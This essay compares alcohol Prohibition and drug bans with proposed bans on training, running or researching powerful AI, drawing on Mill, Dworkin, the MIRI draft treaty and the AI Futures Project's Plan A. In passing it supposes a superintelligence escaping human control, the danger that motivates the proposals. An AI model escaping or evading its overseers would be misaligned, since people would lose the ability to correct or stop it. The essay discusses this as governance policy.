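# Alcohol prohibition and drug bans as lessons for protective bans on AI

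## Alcohol prohibition, drug bans and the AI bans now proposed

Under Prohibition, the United States banned making and selling alcoholic drinks nationwide from January 1920 to December 1933. Drug bans, which have lasted much longer, are laws backed by United Nations treaties that forbid heroin, cocaine and many other substances outside medicine and science. Some researchers and politicians now want governments to forbid the development of the most powerful AI systems because they think such systems could endanger everyone. Critics often answer that such a ban would fail the way Prohibition and the war on drugs failed.

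It is hard to judge the comparison without knowing what the alcohol and drug laws banned and what the AI proposals would ban. Prohibition in particular banned less than its name suggests.

### What Prohibition forbade

Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states in December 1917. On 16 January 1919 Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it, which met the three-quarters requirement, and the ban took effect a year later. The amendment prohibits "the manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" as beverages, along with their import and export, but does not mention drinking them. It gives Congress and the states shared power to enforce the ban.

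The Eighteenth Amendment does not define "intoxicating", so Congress did so in the National Prohibition Act, usually called the Volstead Act, which became law over President Wilson's veto on 28 October 1919. The Act set the limit at half a per cent of alcohol by volume, so the ban covered beer and light wine as well as spirits. A first conviction for making or selling liquor could bring a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in jail. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum to $10,000 and five years.

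The Act left a good deal alone. It did list possession among the forbidden acts, but with an exception wide enough to cover most private drinkers: people could keep liquor in their own homes for themselves, their families and their guests, provided they had come by it lawfully. A household that had filled its cellar before the ban began could therefore go on drinking from it for as long as the bottles lasted. Drinking was never a federal crime, and in 1930 the Supreme Court held, in *United States v. Farrar*, that a person who merely bought illegal liquor to drink had not broken the Act either. (Some states had stricter laws of their own.)

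People could also obtain newly made alcohol legally. Doctors with a permit could prescribe up to a pint of spirits per patient every ten days. Clergy could obtain wine for religious rites, and industry could use alcohol as a solvent or raw material. The law also exempted people who made "nonintoxicating cider and fruit juices" for use at home. The courts did not hold those juices to the half-per-cent limit, so households could in practice make wine. Home-brewed beer and home-distilled spirits stayed illegal.

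The federal ban ended in two steps in 1933. Congress allowed weak beer to be sold again in April, and on 5 December the states finished ratifying the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth and left most alcohol law to the states.

### From the Harrison Act to the Controlled Substances Act

American drug control, like Prohibition, first targeted suppliers. The Harrison Act of December 1914 was written as a tax law. It required anyone who imported, made, sold or dispensed opium or coca products to register with the Treasury, pay a small annual tax and keep records. Doctors could still supply these drugs to patients in the course of professional practice. In 1916 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's clause on possession covered only people required to register, so it did not apply to ordinary users.

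US drug law became stricter in stages. In 1919 the Supreme Court ruled in *Webb v. United States* that an order written just to keep an addicted person supplied was not a genuine prescription. For habitual users, this turned a tax on a legal trade into something close to a ban. Congress brought cannabis under a similar tax law in 1937 and increased the penalties for drug offences in the 1950s.

In 1961, governments merged most of the earlier drug treaties into the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Countries that join it agree to limit the production, trade, use and possession of the listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. They also agree to make possession a punishable offence, within the limits of their constitutions, but governments have disagreed about whether this must include possessing small amounts for personal use.

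The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 replaced the patchwork of tax laws. It sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I, which in 1970 included heroin, LSD and cannabis, is for drugs with no accepted medical use. The Act allows manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies registered with the federal government to supply drugs in the other schedules. It also punishes simple possession without a prescription, originally with up to a year in prison for a first offence.

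The main legal difference from Prohibition is that federal drug law bans possession even by people who don't intend to sell. Under federal law, a person could keep a bottle of pre-war whisky at home in 1925, but keeping heroin at home in 1975 was a crime.

### Compute, training, inference and open weights

The AI proposals use a few technical terms. A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, sometimes trillions of them. During training, computers feed the model enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

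Companies do this work on AI chips, specialised processors found in data centres but not in household laptops or phones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses one such chip, Nvidia's H100, as its standard of comparison. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

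Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 such chips, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. The weights are also easy to move. Barnett puts the largest openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

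### Three kinds of AI ban

"Banning AI" can therefore mean quite different laws. A training ban prohibits training models above a set amount of compute. It would apply to the few companies and governments that own thousands of chips. A use ban prohibits possessing or running existing models, and would apply to anyone with a copy of the weights and a small cluster. A research ban prohibits work that would make powerful AI cheaper or easier to train. It would restrict scientists and engineers, including what they may publish and teach.

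The three depend on one another. Suppose a government bans large training runs but leaves research free. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations) today would take a hundredth of that in a little over four years, and the government would have to keep lowering its limit. Barnett gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the limit might have to fall much faster.

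If someone trains a dangerous model before a training ban takes effect, governments would have to control inference as well. Barnett thinks this may prove prohibitively difficult, because it would mean monitoring even small clusters, and because no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy of the model. For this reason, people who favour a training ban mostly want it early, and hope never to need a ban on use.

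### The Superintelligence Statement

The best-known call for a ban, and the least detailed, is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Scher and colleagues report that the statement would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, counts more than 800 prominent figures among the signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

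The statement includes no compute limit, no enforcing body and no way to recognise superintelligence while it is being developed. It is a demand that governments prevent an outcome by whatever law they choose. In practice that law would have to ban training, and probably research too, since nobody can forbid the use of a system that does not exist yet.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour set out the position of ControlAI, a campaign group that supports an international prohibition on superintelligence but opposes a ban on building new data centres in the United States. They argue that a data centre ban would lead companies to turn to better algorithms or build abroad, and that America would be disarming alone. The prohibition they prefer would include monitoring of the chips and models that lead up to superintelligence, with provisions that take effect only once enough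 countries have joined.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

The most fully drafted ban comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They start from the premise that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. Their proposal is a draft treaty, with articles and definitions, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

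Its central measure is a training ban with two thresholds. Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. There is no oversight below 10²². The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that limit to train, and the drafters put the number of existing models above it in mid-2025 at 50 to 100.

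A second rule would keep people from evading the first by requiring any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP, so they would need about two years for a run at the prohibited level. The numbers are openly provisional. The limit was eight H100s in an earlier draft that Scher presented in August 2025, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

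The agreement would let people go on running existing models, including those above the threshold, because the drafters judge these safe enough and see no feasible way to stop people using weights that are already public. It would forbid retraining old models with more than 10²³ FLOP. This closely resembles the Volstead Act, which banned production but let people drink the alcohol they already had at home. Unlike a stock of alcohol, though, model weights are not used up, so the agreement would not make today's AI scarcer.

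The draft also contains a research ban, although the drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". It would cover work that advances general AI abilities or undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for things like self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The drafters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. In his talk, though, Scher named verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

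The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a single AI project under global monitoring and a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), subtitled "Plan A", does not propose a full ban, though it is often grouped with these proposals and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a call to slow everything down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the plan as a year-by-year story of what governments should do. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group thinks it would have arrived in 2030 without government action.

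The plan would limit AI capability and raise the limit over time. The fullest summary is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks there for himself. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the old ones and put them all in data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. As described in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo's plan allows that pause to go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the limit could become a lasting ban on anything stronger.

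Part of the plan is a flat prohibition, under which the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. They would not search for copies of the old ones, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so this too is a ban on producers. He compares the plan's chip rules to the licensed side of American drug law, under which factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax or Adderall must register and allow inspections, but the drugs stay on sale. This comparison is more exact than the usual one with the war on drugs, at least for the chips.

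Plan A's approach to research is almost the opposite of MIRI's. It forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors at runaway speed, but otherwise calls for companies to publish how they train their models, partly so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication would let someone find a far more efficient method, and that only limits on sharing knowledge would slow the field. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

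*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, reports that the plan's authors considered a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S. They do not recommend it because they expect such an agreement to be unstable and too few people to support it. In the same comment thread, though, one of them allowed that it "might even be better than Plan A".

| Proposal | Training | Use of existing models | Research |
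|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Prohibits developing superintelligence; no compute limit | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitored from 10²² | Legal; heavy retraining banned | Banned where it advances general AI or weakens monitoring |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Allowed under a rising ceiling, with a pause in the mid-2030s; no new open-weight models after 2030 | Legal | Runaway automated research banned; the rest made public |

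None of the three asks for a use ban on today's models.

### What governments and companies have done so far

As of October 2026 no state appears to have enacted a training ban, a use ban or a research ban of the kind described here. Scher and colleagues, who want such a ban, say the political will does not yet exist. Browne, who also wants one, in 2026 urged Britain to begin by prohibiting superintelligence on its own soil, which it had evidently not done. Plan A, or something like it, has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening by its authors' estimate, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

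Governments have taken smaller steps. Alexander reports that the US government temporarily banned one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. He also describes American rules from January 2026 that keep the trade in AI chips legal but require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and have their chips tested by an outside laboratory.

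Prohibition offers few lessons about pauses that companies choose themselves, because nobody breaks a law by ignoring one. Anthropic decided on its own to keep another model, Mythos, from the public. It can reverse that decision whenever it likes, and its rivals are free to carry on. The distinction between a voluntary pause and a government ban is not entirely clear, though. Astral Codex Ten puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing how companies now delay releases until they can satisfy the government about cyber safeguards, and Alexander presumes that officials would have taken an interest in Mythos if Anthropic had not held it back.

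## What a protective ban is, and the argument from past bans to AI

A protective ban is a law that forbids a whole population from having or doing something, or forbids others from supplying it, in order to protect that population. Prohibition and the drug laws are examples, since governments tried to protect people from alcohol and drugs by keeping these substances away from them. A law against dumping chemicals in a river is different because it restricts a factory to protect people downstream, who don't buy the chemicals and can't escape the harm by choosing differently.

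Many bans are meant to protect both users and other people. Supporters of Prohibition wanted to protect drinkers, but also the wives and children whom drinkers beat or left without money. The distinction still matters. The usual moral objection to Prohibition is that adults may decide for themselves what to drink, and a factory owner can't use that objection to defend dumping chemicals. Whether an AI company can use it depends on whom the ban is meant to protect.

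### A ban on selling also restricts the buyer

The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed a liquor ban in *On Liberty* (1859), sixty years before Prohibition. Maine had banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks in 1851, other states had copied the Maine Law, and a pressure group called the Alliance wanted the same in Britain. Mill's general rule was that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and he thought drinking mostly concerned the drinker.

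Mill accepted that society may in principle regulate the sale of drink, because trade affects other people. A supporter of the Maine Law could therefore say that it left drinkers alone and restricted only sellers. Mill answered that banning the sale of alcoholic drinks "is in fact, as it is intended to be, prohibition of their use". He argued that the state might as well forbid a man to drink wine as make it impossible for him to get any. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he took the same view of China's ban on importing opium.

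The Alliance's secretary replied that, whatever drink did to the drinker, the liquor trade harmed him personally by causing disorder and by creating poverty that he paid taxes to relieve. Mill thought this reasoning would justify almost any law, since it gave everyone a claim on everyone else's good behaviour. He thought the law should step in only where there was definite damage or a definite risk of it. It could punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, or a man who got drunk again after having been violent when drunk.

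Mill wrote that it would be right to ban making and selling poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. But people also bought poisons for useful purposes, so he preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose.

People disagree about superintelligence in much the same way. MIRI's drafters see it as close to the poison that has no innocent use. Someone who expects it to cure diseases would compare it to an ordinary poison and prefer something like the register. Plan A's chip rules, which Scott Alexander compares to the rules for controlled medicines, are closer to the register than to the ban.

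### Pure and impure paternalism

Philosophers call a law paternalistic when it limits people's freedom for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) distinguishes two forms. In pure paternalism, the law restricts the same people it protects, as when it makes car passengers wear seat belts. In impure paternalism, the law also restricts other people. For example, a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

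Dworkin considers the cigarette ban paternalistic, even though it stops a company from making other people ill, as a pollution law does. Smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, so it needs "the active cooperation of the victim", whereas people who live near a polluting factory get ill whatever they decide. A cigarette maker can at least say that nobody is complaining about him. Dworkin thinks impure paternalism may need a stronger justification than the pure kind, because the manufacturer loses some freedom without getting the benefit.

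The lack of a complaint also makes enforcement harder. A man who buys illegal whisky has no reason to report the seller to the police, unlike a family living beside a polluting factory, which has good reason to report the owner.

Dworkin also describes laws that look paternalistic but need not be. Suppose all the workers in a trade would like a forty-hour week, but each fears losing out to those who work longer. A legal limit gives them what they already want but could not get individually. Dworkin takes this point from Mill, who thought such laws give effect to people's judgement of their own interests instead of overruling it.

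An AI training ban could work like this if companies and governments were each willing to slow down provided the others did. ControlAI's condition that enough countries join first fits this reasoning. The reasoning applied little to Prohibition, since a drinker who wanted to quit did not usually need the rest of the country to quit first. Even when the parties share a wish to slow down, the ban still needs enforcement because, as Dworkin points out, each party gains most by breaking such a rule while the others keep to it.

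Most later philosophers have found Mill's rule too strict. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) summarizes Dworkin as allowing restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life. Joel Feinberg, whom Arneson also discusses, would let the state prevent self-harm mainly when the person isn't really acting voluntarily. Feinberg's test makes a ban on a strongly addictive drug easier to defend than a ban on beer.

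Dworkin finds two objections to paternalism in Mill. The first is that it does more harm than good, because the state usually knows less about people's interests than they do. Whether this is true depends on the facts, and Dworkin suggests it is probably false for some laws, such as those against heroin. The second is that coercing adults for their own good fails to treat them as independent people, even when it works. The argument from Prohibition to AI is closer to the first objection, because it is about whether bans work. A person could accept it and still think that governments had the right to impose them.

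### Schrad on the liquor traffic

Mark Schrad, a political scientist at Villanova University, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *3 things you didn't know about Prohibition on its 100th anniversary* (2017) that we have misunderstood whom the prohibitionists were fighting. He says they opposed the liquor traffic, meaning the business of selling drink, and not the drinker. He quotes Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who introduced the Eighteenth Amendment, as saying that he was fighting the traffic and not trying to prevent "the personal use of drink". William Johnson, another well-known prohibitionist, compared liquor laws to the laws against selling rotten meat and impure milk.

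Schrad also thinks prohibitionists had a fair complaint against the state, which by the early twentieth century drew a third of its income from liquor taxes. His later book, *Smashing the Liquor Machine*, extends the argument to temperance movements around the world and describes prohibition as "a progressive shield" for exploited peoples (quoted in Christianity Today, 2021).

Reviewers have doubted that anyone can separate the seller from the drinker so cleanly. Reason's *The Fuzzy Moral Line Between Drinkers and Bartenders* points out that liquor merchants exist only because people want to drink, and that Gandhi's followers, whom Schrad admires, shouted abuse at customers outside Indian liquor shops. The Critic's *Smashed stereotypes or revisionist reveries* notes that a draft of the amendment that Congress considered in 1914 would have banned manufacture "for sale". The 1917 text dropped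 those two words, so the ban also covered people who brewed beer at home for themselves. The reviewer asks why campaigners would want that if they opposed only the trade.

The change of wording is good evidence because it shows what the campaigners did with the law, not just what they said about it. It doesn't prove that Sheppard was insincere, since an exemption for home brewing might have become a loophole for people who brewed to sell. But even if Schrad is right about the motives, Mill's point stands, because someone who wanted a beer in 1925 had the same trouble getting a legal one whether Congress had meant to restrict him or the brewery.

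A training ban would have a milder version of this effect. It would target a few large companies, but it would also stop the public from using the stronger models those companies would have built. People would keep the models they already had.

### The drinker, the cigarette maker, the AI laboratory and the user

A law that punished drinking for the sake of the drinker's health would be pure paternalism. The Volstead Act was mostly impure paternalism, since it restricted brewers and distillers to protect drinkers, though it also made life harder for drinkers. A ban on making cigarettes is also impure paternalism insofar as it protects smokers. Part of the case for such a ban today would be that smoke harms people nearby, which isn't a paternalistic reason.

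Like a ban on making cigarettes, a ban on training AI stops a company from supplying something that many people want. But by Dworkin's test, an AI laboratory is more like the polluting factory than the cigarette maker, because the danger that campaigners describe does not need the victim's cooperation. If a superintelligence escaped human control, someone who had never used a computer would be in as much danger as the laboratory's customers.

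A training ban is still a protective ban under the definition above, because the whole population would both go without the product and get the protection. But its main justification is preventing harm to people who never chose the risk. Mill thought that when a danger is uncertain, only the person who runs the risk can judge whether it is worth running. A company cannot use that argument to defend a decision that puts everyone else at risk too.

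All this assumes that the danger is real. Someone who expects superintelligence to be safe sees a ban on it roughly as a brewer saw Prohibition in 1920, as the government stopping a company from making something its customers want.

A use ban is harder to classify because who gets harmed depends on what the user is doing. People who follow a chatbot's bad financial advice mostly harm themselves, so a ban to protect them would be pure paternalism. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms other people, but a government can punish hacking without banning the model, much as Mill would punish the violent drunk and leave other drinkers alone. A ban on running a model at all is easiest to defend when the model would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, which MIRI's drafters don't believe of today's models.

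A research ban restricts people whose work harms nobody until somebody else applies it. Mill wrote that "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do", although he had doubts about people who give the advice for profit. He was discussing acts that concern only the person who does them, but the rule suggests that a research ban is justified only if there is also a training ban. It would be odd to let companies train a powerful model while forbidding scientists to tell them how to do it cheaply.

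### The argument in five premises

Critics of AI bans usually mention Prohibition or the war on drugs in a sentence or two and leave the reader to fill in the rest. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People go on wanting the forbidden thing after the ban begins.
2. Suppliers who break the law, or who live beyond its reach, can provide it.
3. Enforcement becomes expensive, and it falls on some offenders while others who do the same thing go free.
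4. The public stops accepting the law.
5. Legislators repeal the law, or people ignore it.

Therefore a ban on AI would fail too.

Parts of this argument are older than Prohibition. Mill noted in 1859 that several American states, including Maine, had repealed their liquor laws because they could not enforce them. He thought police could never close every gambling house, but could make the owners hide them so that only people who went looking would find one. He also expected people with any independence of character to rebel against forced temperance and see breaking the law as brave. His example was the reign of Charles II, when open debauchery became fashionable after years of Puritan rule.

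The five premises are about past bans, but the conclusion is about AI. To reach it, the critic has to assume that AI resembles alcohol and drugs in whatever respects made the premises true. Most of the serious disagreement is about this assumption, which may hold for some of the three kinds of AI ban but not others. The table below shows what each premise would mean for each kind.

| Premise | Training ban | Use ban | Research ban |
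|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Demand | Companies, armies and customers still want stronger models | People still want to run the models they have | Researchers still want to find better methods |
| 2. Supply | Someone gathers enough AI chips for a large run and hides them, or works in a country outside the agreement | Someone keeps a copy of the weights and a small cluster | Someone works privately and passes on the results |
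| 3. Enforcement | Inspectors must find and watch large clusters | Police must search for files and small clusters | Officials must watch scientists and what they publish |
| 4. Consent | The public comes to see the danger as exaggerated, or the cost as too high | Users resent losing something they rely on | Scientists and the public see the law as censorship |
| 5. Repeal | Governments raise the compute limit or leave the treaty | Governments legalize the models or stop looking for them | Governments drop the law or stop applying it |

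The premises depend on one another. If nobody can train a large model illegally, strong demand will produce lobbying but no black market, and governments will have fewer offenders to pursue. A ban could also end without going through every step. If most people never believed in the danger, a government might repeal a training ban that nobody had broken.

Bans also differ in how much leakage they can have before they fail. Leakage is the share of the forbidden activity that continues despite a ban. An alcohol ban with 50 per cent leakage still halves drinking, and some people live longer as a result. But if MIRI's drafters are right about the danger of superintelligence, one successful violation of a ban on it could be enough to kill everyone.

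On the other hand, an AI ban might not have to last forever to be useful. Many prohibitionists wanted a permanently sober country, so repeal after fourteen years was a defeat for them. A training ban that collapsed after twenty years would still have given researchers twenty more years to work on alignment.

### Who makes the argument

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) replies to the Superintelligence Statement and relies almost entirely on the first two premises. The author thinks investors, armies and governments want superintelligence too much to give it up. If Western countries banned the research, he expects it would move to China, to states like North Korea, and to criminals working with leaked code in "underground labs". He adapts an old slogan about outlawed goods: "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it".

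He says little about whether those outlaws could get enough chips, which is the main thing a training ban would try to prevent. China is a more serious problem, but only for a ban limited to Western countries. MIRI's draft treaty would include China, so the better objection to it is that China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

The essay also cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause training their strongest models for six months. The companies carried on. This is good evidence that they won't stop just because people ask them to, but it is little evidence of what they would do if a law required it.

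Some sceptics make a narrower argument about hardware. AI companies use enormous data centres because that is currently the easiest way to make progress. If governments closed that route, researchers who wanted to continue would work on methods that need few chips or no specialised ones. The sceptics think a ban could therefore resemble the war on drugs more than the nuclear controls its supporters hope to emulate. The war on drugs pushed the trade out of regulators' reach and in some cases made the drugs stronger. These sceptics accept that a ban would gain some time but doubt that it would lower the overall risk, because the people who eventually built the forbidden system would be working in secret and without safety rules.

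This is a stronger argument than the one about underground laboratories, because it gives a mechanism that applies to AI in particular. One reply is to ban the research as well. Another is that a ban doesn't need to hold forever if people use the extra decades well.

For *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years, counting only bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about forty. A few lasted for centuries, such as Japan's restrictions on guns and Ming China's on ocean-going ships, but in his chart the later bans are much shorter. Kelly concludes that bans are "in effect postponements". In his view, governments can delay a particular version of a technology but can't get rid of the technology itself.

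Kelly may be right that bans have become shorter, but his chart can't establish this because it includes only bans that have ended. If the chart were drawn in 2010, a ban that began in 1710 could appear with any length up to 300 years, but a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had ended within 20 years. Recent bans would therefore look short even if bans were lasting as long as they ever did.

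He is more careful than his title suggests. He says it is much harder to judge whether bans work while they last, and that some people, such as the Amish, find a delay useful enough. Such a delay is close to what the AI Futures Project wants from Plan A. His point that a technology banned in one place thrives in another counts mainly against national bans, and most proposed AI bans are international.

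### Nuclear weapons and abandoned technologies

People who think an AI ban could work usually cite examples other than alcohol and drugs, most often nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare AI chips to the enriched uranium and plutonium in bombs. Both are physical goods that few suppliers can make, so a government may be able to control them even when it can't control the knowledge of how to use them.

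The works Hatz reviews also list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are a single kind of weapon, while companies use AI throughout the economy. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, but private companies lead in AI. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of trained weights, which anyone can copy. People also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

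The record of nuclear controls is also mixed. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

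The record is more discouraging for a research ban. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, finds that he had at best limited success. Soviet spies later got through the security around the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

The second set of examples is technologies that people could have developed but didn't, or started developing and then abandoned. Governments have started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. American regulators approved no new nuclear power stations between 1978 and 2012, and the rest of the economy kept growing. A Chinese court jailed the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies. People tend to forget cases like these because unbuilt weapons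 leave much less of a mark on history than those that were used, so most of us probably underestimate how often restraint has worked.

These examples also call for some caution. Governments gave up many of the technologies because they were expensive or didn't work well, as with nuclear-powered aircraft, not because a law forbade them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but secretly kept making them. Restraint also seems easier when a project takes a long time to pay off and a single institution controls it. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model as they go and are competing with one another.

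Still, these cases illustrate that it is usually easier to stop people from inventing a technology than to stop it from spreading, because once it exists people know it works and can copy it. The comparison with alcohol hides this, since people had been making alcohol for thousands of years when Congress banned it. A training ban would try to prevent models that don't exist yet, while a use ban would have to deal with models already on people's hard drives.

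### How the choice of comparison can settle the answer

It seems sensible to predict how an AI ban would turn out by looking at how similar bans did, but it is hard to decide which bans are similar. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The same case belongs to many groups, and the groups have different track records.

An AI ban would prohibit something many people want, as bans on alcohol and cannabis do. It would also control a dangerous technology that needs scarce equipment, as nuclear weapons controls do. Kelly would count it among large-scale bans on technology and expect it to postpone AI rather than stop it. It would also be an attempt to stop something before anyone has built it, and the record of such attempts looks better. All four descriptions are accurate, but choosing one at the start largely determines the conclusion, and each conclusion has plenty of real history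 to support it.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher whom Hatz cites, has collected other analogies for AI, including the invention of fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens.

Counting more cases doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide which cases to count. Some of the most relevant groups of cases are also very small. Researchers in Hatz's review point out that there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened under other policies.

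Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot, because the differences are informative. For example, they can help explain why a policy that worked for uranium might not work for software. We can compare Prohibition with AI in the same way, by taking each premise of the argument, asking what made it true of alcohol, and checking whether a particular AI ban shares that feature, rather than asking whether AI is like alcohol in general.

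The second premise is more plausible for some AI bans than for others. Illegal suppliers could replace the breweries because almost anyone can make alcohol from sugar, yeast and simple equipment. Illegal suppliers could not replace legal ones so easily under a training ban, as long as large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. A use ban would be much more like alcohol prohibition in this respect, since people can copy a published model in full and run it on a small cluster. Under a research ban, illegal suppliers would need knowledge that thousands of people already have.

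## How far past bans reduced drinking and drug use

Most economists who have estimated the effect of Prohibition find that Americans drank less, at least at first, but they disagree about how much less and for how long. People who say that Prohibition did not work usually mean that Americans went on drinking. Many did, but that does not show how much drinking fell. Even if the ban had cut drinking by half, the speakeasies, the illegal bars of the 1920s, would still have had plenty of customers.

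### Measuring drink that nobody recorded

Governments can normally estimate how much people drink from alcohol tax records. Bootleggers paid no tax, so for the years after 1920 researchers have to use measures that rise and fall with drinking. The most common is the death rate from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver usually caused by heavy drinking. Others include admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness.

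Cirrhosis usually takes years of drinking to develop, so an increase in drinking may not affect the death rate for a long time. A sharp fall in drinking can affect it sooner, because the liver partly recovers when a person stops. Cirrhosis deaths are also a poor measure of changes among light drinkers, because the disease mainly affects heavy drinkers. Arrests for drunkenness respond to changes in drinking immediately, but they also depend on the police, who could make Prohibition look successful by arresting fewer drunks.

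Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, checked how well cirrhosis deaths track drinking in sixteen countries with good records of drinking from the 1950s to the 1990s. Countries that drank more had more cirrhosis deaths, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Italy, Austria and Hungary did not fit the pattern well, and in many countries the death rate moved in ways that drinking did not.

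### How much less Americans drank

The economist Clark Warburton published one of the first detailed estimates of Prohibition's effect on drinking in 1932. He found that Americans may have bought 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Mark Thornton, who considers Prohibition a failure, cites this estimate in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks the drop was small for the effort involved, and adds that drinking had been rising again since 1922.

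Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate how much people drank. It estimated that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to 60–70 per cent within several years. Drinking stayed at about that level just after repeal and returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade.

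Surprisingly, drinking did not jump when Prohibition was repealed in 1933. Perhaps the ban was no longer reducing it by then. But repeal also came during the Great Depression, when people had less money to spend on drink, and some had presumably lost the habit.

If we compare the Prohibition years with earlier ones, we attribute the effects of any other changes to the ban. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 people per 100,000 a year during Prohibition, compared with 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But Dills and Miron point out that the death rate began to drift down in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its lowest level by 1919, the year before the ban took effect. Several researchers have compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and concluded that Prohibition nearly halved the rate, but that comparison includes the decline before the ban.

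Dills and Miron doubt that state laws explain the early fall, although thirty-two states adopted their own prohibition before 1920. Most of these states were rural, and the steepest declines came in places like New York and Pennsylvania, which had no such law. Many of the state laws were also weak. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

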